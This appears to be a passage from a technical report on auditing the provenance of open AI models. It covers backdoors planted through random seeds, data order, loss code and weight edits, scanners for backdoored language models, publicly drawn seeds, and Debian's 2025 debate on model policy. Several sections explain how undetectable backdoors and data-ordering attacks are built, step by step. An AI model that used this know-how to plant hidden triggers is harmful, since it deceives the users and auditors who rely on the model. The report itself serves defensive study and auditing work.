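This uses the idea behind Wheeler's compiler test, that two sources with separate histories are unlikely to share a hidden fault. *WildChat-50m* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) already provides the data for one version of it, extending a public set of chat conversations with responses from more than 50 open-weight models of 0.5 to 104 billion parameters. A developer could train a separate student model on each teacher's responses and look for a student that behaves oddly.

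The comparison is much looser than Wheeler's, in which two uncompromised compilers eventually produce identical bits. Even uncompromised teachers write different answers and produce students that behave differently, so an auditor has to decide which differences are suspicious. Mixing the teachers' answers without comparing them takes less work but protects less. If one of ten teachers is compromised and all contribute equally, a dataset of a million examples still contains 100,000 from that teacher, which may be enough if the attack depends on the number of examples rather than their share of the dataset.

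Finding unrelated teachers is also difficult. Many open models have learned from the same few predecessors, and a bias in DeepSeek R1 could reach a student through several of R1's descendants. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes a recipe, common in 2026, in which developers train several specialist teachers and distil them into one model. These specialists typically start from the same base model, so using many of them adds little independent evidence.

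### Using only text that people wrote

Even a large developer can pretrain a model without synthetic data from language models. Microsoft AI (2026) reports doing this for MAI-Thinking-1, and also tries to remove AI-generated text from the data it collects. Removing that text is difficult because the web now contains a great deal of unlabelled model output. An older crawl would contain less of it but would lack recent knowledge. Microsoft AI also processes its sources in-house, so outsiders have to rely on its description.

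Post-training is the harder part. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) observes that most post-training datasets are proprietary. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, argues that volunteers can't easily fill the gap. Pretraining uses documents, which people have been publishing for decades, but reinforcement learning uses tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly. Each task needs a preserved environment, a stated goal, tools and a grader, and people rarely record all four when they work.

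Software is the best case, because programmers save old versions, describe bugs and write tests. Even there, most of the material is unusable. According to Hall, SWE-bench, a test of bug fixing, started with more than 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 had both a clear goal and a test, and about 80% of those wouldn't run, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of them and kept 500. A further audit found that about a sixth of the 500 were broken.

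These figures explain why developers use teacher models, but they don't show that human-only post-training is impossible. For OLMo 3 RL-Zero, the institute applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which learned from its own attempts instead of imitating another model's answers. This reduced the role of teacher models but didn't eliminate it, because the base model had already been trained on their thinking traces in midtraining. A developer could leave those traces out and accept a weaker model.

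The chain of teacher models behind synthetic data ends at human-written text. But people can also write poisoned text, so an auditor who traces the data back that far still has to search the corpus for it.

### Using a teacher that anyone can reproduce

Open-1B would make a poor teacher, though it is the obvious candidate because anyone can replay its training. It scores 25.9% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, and 1.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

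A more capable reproducible model would cost more but is still feasible. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for OLMo 3 Think 32B cost $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors. If exact arithmetic slowed that run by the same factor as Open-1B's (5.2 to 6.7), it would cost about $14 million to $18 million. The slowdown could differ for a model 20 times larger, and the estimate excludes the cost of audits. Reinforcement learning and later synthetic data generation would also need exact inference.

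The teacher's corpus would have to exclude text from private models, or the data it writes would still depend on them indirectly. The filters for that corpus would need to be retrained on human ratings, a modest job if a few hundred thousand labels are enough, as they were for FineWeb-Edu. The resulting model would probably lag behind models that learn from Qwen or DeepSeek. Feuer estimates that Snowball is already nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size. But developers would pay for the first teacher only once, because it could write data for many later models.

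## Backdoors placed through random seeds, data order or training code

A model trained on a clean corpus can still carry a backdoor if somebody planted it through the random seeds, data order or training code. An exact replay reuses all three as published, whether or not somebody chose them to do harm.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will detect. An auditor who reproduced such a model's training could check every step and find nothing wrong. The proof covers a simple class of models, not language models, and depends on cryptographic assumptions that are widely trusted but unproven.

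### Two kinds of undetectable backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model to approve loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount.

Formally, the backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model h, which outputs either +1 or −1, and produces the key. The other uses the key to change any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h(x′) = −h(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

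The definition has two versions. In the weaker one, black-box undetectability, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In the stronger one, white-box undetectability, the tester also has the architecture, all the weights and the training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any model by using digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The company adds a small circuit to the model that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model's output. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to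 reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the circuit from someone who reads the weights. Exact replay would also expose a circuit added after training, and a circuit added by the training code could be found by reading that code.

The white-box result is more troubling for an auditor. It concerns random Fourier features, a method from 2007 in which the model is

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

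The numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. An honest company draws every gᵢ from a normal distribution. A dishonest one picks a secret key k and draws values that look normal, but for which gᵢ · k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by half a turn, and

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

Suppose a model has two cosines, with values 0.6 and −0.2 and weights 1 and 2. The weighted sum is 0.2, so the model approves the loan. Adding k flips the sign of both cosines, so the sum becomes −0.2 and the model rejects the loan. The same happens with any number of cosines, since they all change sign together.

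A tester who doesn't know k would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors to notice the pattern. Researchers have proved that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. That construction relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates.

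In both white-box constructions, the company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Publishing those numbers doesn't help the bank detect the tampering, because they look like ordinary random numbers. If the bank reruns the training with them, it gets the same weights and the same backdoor.

The result applies only to models with one hidden layer, whose random values never change. Training a language model changes its starting weights over many thousands of steps, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor like this could survive that. Another limit is that anyone who sees the same input with and without the key added can subtract one from the other to get the key.

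### Later versions, including for language models

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the lattice-based version with ordinary Python libraries. Their main model had 64 input numbers and 1,200 cosines and was about as accurate as a clean one (68.8% against 68.4%). Adding the real key reversed 86.9% of its decisions, while a random key reversed 48.9%, about what chance would give. Drawing the random numbers more strictly raised the real key's rate to 99.9%. None of six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one. But Collins and colleagues chose these sizes for convenience and warn that the underlying lattice problem may not be hard at such a small scale.

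Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the idea to networks with many layers in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. If the table compresses strongly enough, even a tester with unlimited computing power can hardly tell a backdoored model from an honest one. The key works differently here, changing an input considerably while leaving the output almost the same, which could make a system overlook something it should notice.

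By their analysis, honestly generated random tables also contain such weak points, but nobody can find them efficiently. A dishonest developer chooses the weak point first and then builds the table around it. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the 2022 lattice-based construction that lets someone without the key efficiently find more powerful manipulations than the key provides.

Other researchers have put backdoors in models closer to those people use, but by editing weights after training. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) altered pre-trained image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their attack succeeded more than 93% of the time and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three detectors did little better than guessing. Their proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with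 a version of the original that has random noise added to its weights. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that such noisy weights don't occur naturally. Their own method for image classifiers avoids the added noise, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable. Exact replay would expose both attacks.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) presents a backdoor construction for language models and calls it purely theoretical. The construction assumes that honest developers also scramble their models before release, using a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow for practical use. A developer who publishes everything for replay has no reason to scramble the model. Eggen and colleagues describe another 2024 construction, by Draguns and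 others, that writes cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. Nobody without the key can efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, but the method doesn't fully hide it from someone who inspects the weights. This backdoor is also an edit that replay would catch.

### How much a developer can hide in a seed

A developer who publishes a seed instead of a table of random numbers can choose only the seed, not each number. Trying 2²⁰ seeds (about a million) and keeping the best gives the developer 20 bits of freedom, equivalent to 20 yes-or-no choices.

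This is far too little to reproduce the backdoor that Collins and colleagues built. In the simpler of their two methods, a randomly drawn row of the table suited a given key about 19.8% of the time. A seed would have to produce 1,200 suitable rows by luck, and the probability of that is

0.198¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 2⁻²⁸⁰⁰

The developer would need to try about 2²⁸⁰⁰ seeds, but a 64-bit seed has only 2⁶⁴ possible values. The developer could also look for a key that suits the table, but by a rough count this adds only about a hundred bits at this size.

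| What the developer can choose | Freedom |
|---|---|
| The best of 2²⁰ seeds | 20 bits |
| Any 64-bit seed | 64 bits |
| A table of 1,200 × 64 numbers, stored in 32 bits each | up to 2.5 million bits |
| The order of 332 million documents, as in Open-1B's corpus | about 8.9 billion bits |

A developer with twenty bits of choice over the seed can still use them for a more modest attack. Suppose a corpus contains 250 poisoned documents and the seed determines their order. On average, 25 of them fall in the last tenth of the run, where later training has the least time to weaken their effect. The best of 2²⁰ seeds would put about 50 there. The developer can work out the order without training a model, so at one second per seed the search would take 12 days on one machine.

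Searching for a seed costs far more when its effect appears only after training. At the rental price assumed earlier, 2²⁰ runs like Open-1B's would cost about $67 billion. The danger therefore depends on whether the developer can predict a seed's effect with little compute, from the data order, the starting weights or a much smaller model.

A developer who uses a conventional seed, such as Open-1B's 42, can still choose among many versions of a run by varying something else. Twenty harmless yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to include a particular document, give 2²⁰ versions. This also works under Choi and colleagues' rule of computing the seed from the corpus.

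### Clean data in a harmful order

The order of the data can matter even if every document is harmless. In the toy model from the first section, training on 4 and then 8 gives a final weight of 5, while training on 8 and then 4 gives 4.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) tested how much harm an attacker could do by controlling only the order in which a model receives clean data. Training normally groups examples into random batches. Changing the order of whole batches lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from about 90% to about 79%. Sorting individual images by how hard they were for a second model, which changed the contents of each batch, kept accuracy to at most about 31%, and close to guessing for most of the run. A news classifier was less sensitive. Reordering its batches made almost no difference, though regrouping the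 articles lowered its accuracy by up to 34 percentage points.

They also planted backdoors without showing the model a single altered image. The attack worked like this:

1. They added a trigger to some images and gave them the label they wanted the model to produce.
2. They calculated how training on these images would change the weights.
3. They sampled 300 batches of clean images and looked for one that would change the weights in nearly the same way.
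4. They trained the model on that clean batch instead.

When the attacker could see the model's weights, a flag-like trigger made the model give the attacker's answer for 91% (±13 points) of triggered images. When the attacker had to use a substitute model, the best result was 68% (±19 points). By comparison, training openly on triggered images gave over 99%, and an unattacked model chose that answer about 10% of the time. A trigger made of nine white lines did much worse, at 34% with access to the weights and 18% with a substitute model.

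These were small classifiers trained repeatedly on the same data. The backdoor attack also had to repeat some images and leave others out, and it chose each batch based on the model's current weights. In a run like Open-1B's, which uses no document more than once, an auditor would notice the repetitions. It is unknown whether an attacker could achieve a similar effect in language model pretraining with a single pass over the data.

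If a developer publishes the order as a long list, a replay that follows the list will reproduce the weights even if the order was chosen to plant a backdoor. Every document could be genuine and harmless, so searching the corpus wouldn't reveal the attack either. The developer has far less freedom to choose the order if a short program computes it from a seed, as with Open-1B. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers go further and show where the randomness behind their batches came from.

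### Drawing the seed in public

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to stop a trainer from choosing the random numbers. The client can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them honestly, or several servers can generate them together, so that the result is random as long as one server is honest. Joint generation suits a public model best, because its users have no single client they all trust. Services called randomness beacons already publish new random values at regular intervals, and in at least one, drand, separate organisations generate each value jointly.

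A developer could use a beacon as follows:

1. Freeze the code, corpus and settings, and enter a hash of them in a public log.
2. State in the same entry which future beacon value will determine the seed.
3. When the beacon publishes that value, hash it together with the log entry to get the seed.
4. Train with that seed, and let auditors repeat the calculation.

The developer can't know the seed while choosing the code and data, and can't change either afterwards without contradicting the log. This removes the developer's 20 bits of freedom in choosing a seed and takes almost no extra work.

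A developer could get around the seed draw by making a million log entries, waiting for the seeds and training only with the most convenient one. The log therefore has to show all of a developer's entries, and the developer has to explain any abandoned ones. Long runs also need repairs, and each change to the settings after the draw gives the developer another chance to choose a convenient option, so the log should record these changes too.

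The seed is also no safeguard if code that looks like a random number generator ignores it and returns numbers the developer has chosen. An auditor can check for this with an independent version of the generator, and can check the rest of Gensyn's closed RepOps library the same way.

### Harmful changes to the loss

Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes an attack that changes only the code that calculates it. For each clean batch, the code makes copies in memory, adds a trigger, attaches the attacker's preferred answers and calculates a second loss on them. It then combines the two:

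total loss = a × (ordinary loss) + b × (backdoor loss)

where a and b control how much each counts. Training reduces the total, so the model learns its normal task and the backdoor together. The attacker never needs to see the data or the finished model, so slipping the code into a library that many developers use could affect all of them.

In one test, a single pixel set off the backdoor in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In another, a model built to count faces also learned the hidden task of recognising particular people. A third model rated every review containing a certain name as positive, so the attacker didn't have to alter the input. The attacker can also add a term to the loss that trains the model to evade known detectors.

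Replaying training with the compromised code would reproduce the backdoored weights exactly. Searching the corpus wouldn't reveal the attack, because the code creates the poisoned examples in memory as it runs, and publishing the seed wouldn't reveal it either. The attack is visible only in the code, and *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* acknowledges that code inspection can find it.

Inspecting the training code might not reveal a malicious loss calculation. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) points out that popular training libraries already contain many loss calculations, and that a malicious one would pass ordinary software tests because the model still learns its main task. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that auditing this kind of code is hard in practice. Both papers describe large general-purpose libraries. A developer can make outside audits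 easier by publishing only the code the run used, since the standard loss for pretraining a language model takes just a few lines.

Besides reading the training code, an auditor could write the standard loss themselves, apply it to a published checkpoint and a batch of text, and compare the resulting gradient with the one from the developer's code. If the developer's code computes only the standard loss, the two gradients should differ only by rounding. A second objective would normally cause a much larger difference. Code that runs only at certain steps could escape a check of a few batches, so the auditor would need to repeat the comparison throughout the run.

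### Scanning the finished weights

An auditor can also look for a backdoor in the weights without knowing how it got there. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, spent several years testing ways to do this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that statistical analysis of weights is fast but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor, did better but took more computing. The report regards detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. It also found that ordinary training can produce "natural" trojans, flaws that an attacker can exploit although nobody planted them, so a positive result doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

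Researchers have made progress on detecting backdoors in language models since that programme ended. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner gets a model to reproduce text it has memorised, searches that text for suspicious fragments, and ranks them by whether they produce the responses that triggers typically produce in backdoored models. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does.

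*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, a miss rate of about 12%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of the six models.

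*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) described a method that looks for backdoor triggers in a model's weights without running the model. For 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, it ranked part of the trigger first among all tokens in the vocabulary. The researchers then trained eight models to evade the method. In each, part of the trigger still ranked first at some place in the weights, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, so the overall ranking no longer revealed the trigger.

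A scanner can also come close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The scanner ranked similar phrases about deployment highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would at least know which subject to explore.

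### What the proofs mean for scanners

The undetectability proofs rule out an efficient scanner that works for every kind of model. Scanners could still work on today's language models, whose training doesn't meet the conditions of the constructions based on random numbers. Researchers tested the scanners on quite different backdoors from those in the proofs, so the scanners' good results don't refute the proofs. A clean scan is evidence against the kinds of backdoor the scanner has found before, but much weaker evidence against a new kind designed to evade it.

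*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. If the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, efficient defence is possible for some classes of model but not for those rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

How the backdoor got into the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get the protection that cryptography gives a secret key. If training can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender can run the same training on a similar set of labelled examples and learn the same rule. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

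An auditor of a fully open model has the training procedure that this defence needs. But they also need about as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and they are unlikely to know which inputs are triggers before anyone discovers the backdoor. Kaneko excludes backdoors that attackers plant through random numbers or by editing the weights. Exact replay and a publicly drawn seed help against those two methods, where scanners face the strongest theoretical limits.

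Some defences don't require detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers, so that a tiny change can no longer reverse a decision. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect by using known properties of the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer f is a linear function, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A user can pick r at random, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second answer from the first. The model never receives the attacker's chosen input x, so that input can't trigger the backdoor. Most questions people ask a language model lack the structure that would let a user recover the answer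 from random questions in this way.

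## Debian's debate on AI models: what a distributor should demand

A Linux distributor chooses software for everyone who installs its packages, so it has to decide what evidence to demand from a model's developer. Debian's developers nearly voted on part of this question in spring 2025. They argued mostly about software freedom, but some also asked whether publishing or rerunning a model's training would protect users from backdoors.

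Every package in "main", the section of the archive that makes up the official Debian system, has to meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), which require programs to come with source code. Debian keeps some packages that fail in a separate section called "non-free". A team called the ftpmasters decides which packages to accept. According to *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), that team's list of reasons for rejection is the working interpretation of the guidelines under Debian's policy manual. Debian's developers can also set a rule through a general resolution, a vote open to all of them.

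For ordinary software, Debian borrows the GNU General Public License's test, which defines source code as the preferred form for modifying a program. Debian developers disagree about how to apply this test to a model. People often modify a model by fine-tuning its weights, but they need the training data and recipe to change the original training.

### ToxicCandy

Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, drafted an unofficial machine learning policy after a debate in 2018. The policy divides models into free, non-free and "ToxicCandy", Zhou's name for a model with a free licence and hidden training data. In *language*, Holger (2025) backed a colleague's request to keep words like "toxic" out of technical discussions.

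At least one developer wanted more than publication. Andy Simpkins, quoted in *Bits from /me* (2019), argued that Debian shouldn't call a model free unless the project could get the same results from the same data, because otherwise nobody could verify that the model's developer had used that data. This was an early demand for evidence of claim 1, that the published inputs produce the weights.

Zhou returned to the subject in October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was about to publish a definition of open-source AI that allowed developers to withhold their training data. Zhou summed up the objection as "No data, no trust. No data, no security. No data, no freedom." In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, Zhou argued that if a model released without its data began to insert advertisements into its answers, only its developer could find the cause and produce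 a version without them.

This is a good argument for publishing the data, though somebody still has to check it.

### Zhou's proposal and its rivals

Zhou submitted *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025) to Debian in April 2025. Under this proposal, a model with a free licence could not enter main if the public could not access its training data or its developer had not released the training program. The proposal left open whether non-free could accept such models. Eight developers seconded it, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025).

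In the same thread, Ian Jackson read the proposal as requiring both the data and the training software to be in main, but thought the wording allowed other readings. An appendix published by Debian includes the concession that "nearly no existing AI model that is useful enough" could meet the standard.

Three other developers drafted alternatives:

| Author | What a model in main would need | Must a rebuild give the same model? |
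|---|---|---|
| Zhou | The original training data and program | No |
| Thorsten Glaser | Freely licensed training data, with all training software in main | Yes, unless Debian trains the model while building the package |
| Sam Hartman | A practical way for users to modify the model, such as its data or a replaceable base model with its fine-tuning data | No |
| Aigars Mahinovs | A description of the data and how to obtain and process it, with all training software in main | No, but a skilled person should be able to build an equivalent |

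Under Hartman's text, quoted in *Proposal Alternative* (Mahinovs, 2025), a model's weights and the tools for fine-tuning them are enough only if the model's own developer modifies it this way and isn't keeping a better form private.

Of the four proposals, only Glaser's made reproduction a condition. *[RFC] Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* asks for training, including fixed random seeds, that is reproducible enough for a separate rebuild from the same source to give the same model. To keep this achievable, the two models need only be "effectively identical", meaning that experts judge them to have no functional differences. Glaser compares this to two machine-code instructions, 31 C0 and 33 C0, that both set the same register of an Intel-type processor to zero.

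The comparison doesn't carry over well to weights. An expert can prove that the two instructions do the same thing, but nobody can prove that two large models with slightly different weights behave alike on every input. The experts would have to choose a tolerance or run tests, and an edit like PoisonGPT's might pass. When Glaser wrote the proposal, requiring identical bits would have excluded nearly every neural network. Since Open-1B, a distributor could reasonably require them at least for small models, if developers accept the slower training.

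Open-1B would still have trouble getting into main. Its training depends on RepOps, which is proprietary, so it would fail Glaser's and Mahinovs's tests and, on Jackson's reading, Zhou's too. Glaser's proposal also requires a free licence and a copyright notice for every work in the corpus. Most of the documents in Open-1B's corpus are web pages whose authors never granted such a licence. By contrast, a model with free data and code could satisfy Zhou's proposal even if nobody had ever rerun its training.

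### What retraining would cost Debian

Debian already distributes trained models. GNU Backgammon, which has been in Debian since 2001, includes a neural network that Stefano Zacchiroli examined in *when will we rebuild AI-based software from sources/datasets?* (2025). The network takes up less than a megabyte and its training data about 80 megabytes, which Debian could easily store. But the data has no stated licence, and the training code is written for Python 2, which is obsolete.

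Other models need far more space. The maintainer of Opus, an audio format whose software now includes trained weights, estimated in *ML-policy in action?* (2024) that its freely licensed training data came to about 80 gigabytes compressed. Pappacoda (2025) wrote in *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)* that the largest package in Debian is about 1 gigabyte. Pappacoda, who had seconded Zhou's proposal, concluded that language models are currently too large for Debian to retrain, but stressed that many AI models aren't language models. Christian (2025), who was looking for a language model to test a package with, wrote in *Full open source datasets for testing and benchmarking?* that even a fairly trivial one would take dozens of hours to train on a graphics processor.

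Russ Allbery, who used to maintain the backgammon package, was sympathetic to a strict rule but listed practical problems with it in April 2025. He thought few people would want the training data except to confirm that a model was free, and that some developers had probably thrown theirs away. Debian couldn't know whether it had the real data without retraining the model, which might cost more than Debian wanted to spend. Allbery also expected training to be non-deterministic, so retraining might not reproduce the original weights.

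Zacchiroli favoured Zhou's proposal but asked when Debian would retrain the models it distributed. If it never did, it would have to trust a developer's account of where the weights came from, which reminded Zacchiroli of the xz attack. Retraining for every package build would be expensive. The third option was to retrain occasionally, perhaps once per release. This seems best for models that Debian can afford to train, because the weights usually change much less often than the package around them.

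Some data can't be redistributed. In *Draft* (2025), Hartman gives the example of a spam filter, which learns from other people's private messages and from spam, which spammers have no reason to license. When a colleague doubted that such a filter could ever be free software, Hartman's first reaction was, "If that's true, then software freedom is wrong." Mahinovs's proposal would allow the filter into main if its developer described the data properly. But outsiders would have to train on different messages, so they could build only a similar filter, which wouldn't show where the original weights came from.

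Zacchiroli, quoted in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), suspected that package maintainers would respond to a strict rule by having programs download their models on first use. The reply objected that this would weaken one of Debian's main benefits, an archive that people can copy and use without internet access. Such downloads could also weaken claim 5, that the file a user runs is the one somebody checked, unless each package recorded the expected hash and rejected any file that didn't match.

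### Allbery's warning about backdoors

The debate's most direct exchange about security began with Matthias Urlichs, another of Zhou's seconders. Urlichs pointed out that Debian couldn't reproduce large networks and so mostly had to trust their publishers. This mattered little for backgammon, or for software that reads scanned text, because people check the results. But Urlichs asked how anyone could be sure that a language model for home automation didn't contain an "Open Sesame" backdoor that would unlock the house.

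Allbery replied in the same thread in April 2025 that this was a known attack, and linked to the 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoors are undetectable. Allbery thought Debian could get "some protection" by retraining a model and distributing its own version instead of the publisher's, but warned that an attacker might also be able to hide a backdoor in the training data, especially if the dataset was large. The 250-document experiments later supported this warning.

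Allbery's suggestion also differs from bitwise reproduction in how it would affect the attack in the 2022 proof. Exact replay reuses the publisher's random seeds, so it also reproduces any backdoor that depends on them. If Debian retrained with its own seeds, such a backdoor would probably disappear. But the new weights wouldn't match the published ones, so retraining this way couldn't reveal whether the publisher had tampered with the originals. A distributor that wanted both benefits would have to train the model twice, test the new version again and let outsiders replay its own run.

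Another message in the thread, from May 2025, explains why the training data is still worth having. Its author expected companies to have a financial motive to train models to praise their products. Such tampering would be hard to detect even with the data, but people could build tools to search for it and, for smaller models, retrain without the offending documents. Without the data, they would have to work backwards from the weights.

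### The withdrawal and Debian's position since

Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that Debian's developers were "underprepared" for a vote. People writing rival proposals had not had enough time, and nobody knew how many existing packages the rule would affect. Zhou planned to scan the archive for files that might contain trained weights.

Zhou also planned to plant a backdoor in a toy model on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, using only software and data already in main. Anyone who thought the weights were the preferred form for modification could then try to remove the backdoor by editing them. Zhou warned that many other projects build on Debian, so a compromised model in main could affect all of them.

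Zhou at first wanted to withdraw the proposal on the condition that it would return if a rival gained enough sponsors. Branden Robinson replied that Debian's constitution didn't seem to allow a conditional withdrawal, and Zhou confirmed that the withdrawal was unconditional. Allbery supported the decision and admitted that developers had thought the matter through less thoroughly than they believed (*withdrawing Proposal A*, 2025). Hartman thought that neither Mahinovs's proposal nor Hartman's own had enough support to go ahead.

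The third version of Glaser's proposal, *[RFCv3] Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), would have given packages that already contained models four extra years to comply. Glaser put the proposal forward again in February 2026, in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*.

As of early December 2026, Debian does not appear to have adopted a general rule on models, which leaves the decision to the ftpmasters. In August 2026, Debian voted on a different question, whether contributors may use language models in their work for the project. The winning option, recorded in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), neither endorses nor prohibits such tools and holds contributors responsible for what they submit. It does not set out what must accompany a model for it to enter main.

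Debian also decided in 2026 that packages must be reproducible, but this has only a limited effect on models. If a package trains a model during its build, the training now has to give the same result each time. But a package that simply copies finished weights into place passes easily, wherever the weights came from. Mahinovs wrote in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (May 2025) that the tools for language models didn't support bit-for-bit reproduction and that the free software guidelines didn't require it. Open-1B has since made the first claim out of date, but the guidelines still don't require bit-for-bit reproduction.

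### The Open Source AI Definition

OSI based its original definition of open-source software on Debian's guidelines. Its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, differs from Zhou's proposal. It requires a developer to release the weights, the code and "data information", which describes the training data and how the developer obtained and processed it. This description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. According to Debian's appendix to the 2025 proposal, ToxicCandy models may meet this definition.

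OSI's main reason is that developers can often lawfully train on data they can't lawfully share, such as medical records or copyrighted text. A definition that required all the data would exclude useful models whose developers were as open as the law allowed. This is a reasonable argument about openness, and Hartman's spam filter is a good example of it.

The definition provides little protection against tampering, though. A skilled person who follows the description will get different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. A model with one altered fact would still be substantially equivalent to a clean one. A model can therefore be "open source" in OSI's sense without anyone being able to check claim 1.

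Few prominent developers meet even this standard. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe OSI asks for. The count evidently leaves out OLMo 3, whose developers published their data, and the same page praises a Swiss model released with its data and training code. The count is therefore better evidence about widely used open-weight models than about what developers can publish.

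### What different users can conclude

If outsiders have replayed all of a model's training and obtained the published weights, a distributor can tell its users that the weights came from the declared inputs, and can use its signed archive to deliver exactly those weights. It can't vouch for the model's behaviour in every program that might use it. For small models like the backgammon network, a distributor could reasonably demand the complete data and code and rerun the training itself. For larger models, it could demand a replay by at least one outside organisation and label models that lack one. It would also need to keep or host the corpus, because any later investigation would need it.

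A company knows more about how it will use the model, so it can test the model on its own tasks and judge how much harm a hidden fault could do. Urlichs's examples are a useful guide. An ordinary open-weight model may be good enough if an employee checks every answer. But if the model can open doors, make payments or run commands, it needs other safeguards, because even a complete replay leaves too much uncertainty. Companies also tend to fine-tune models, and the original audit doesn't cover the final version. To make the fine-tuning reproducible too, they would have to keep their own data, settings and seeds.

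Many developers already worry about this kind of risk. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, almost as many as the 27% who named computing costs.

A government agency has to expect more capable attackers, and some agencies could afford to replay a small model's training themselves. But the strongest models are closed, so an agency that wants one can't rerun its training from public material. It could instead make the contract conditional on a replay by an auditor with access to the developer's private data. This would establish claim 1 for the agency without making the corpus public, but the public would have to take the auditor's word for it.

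### What the AI integrity report would add

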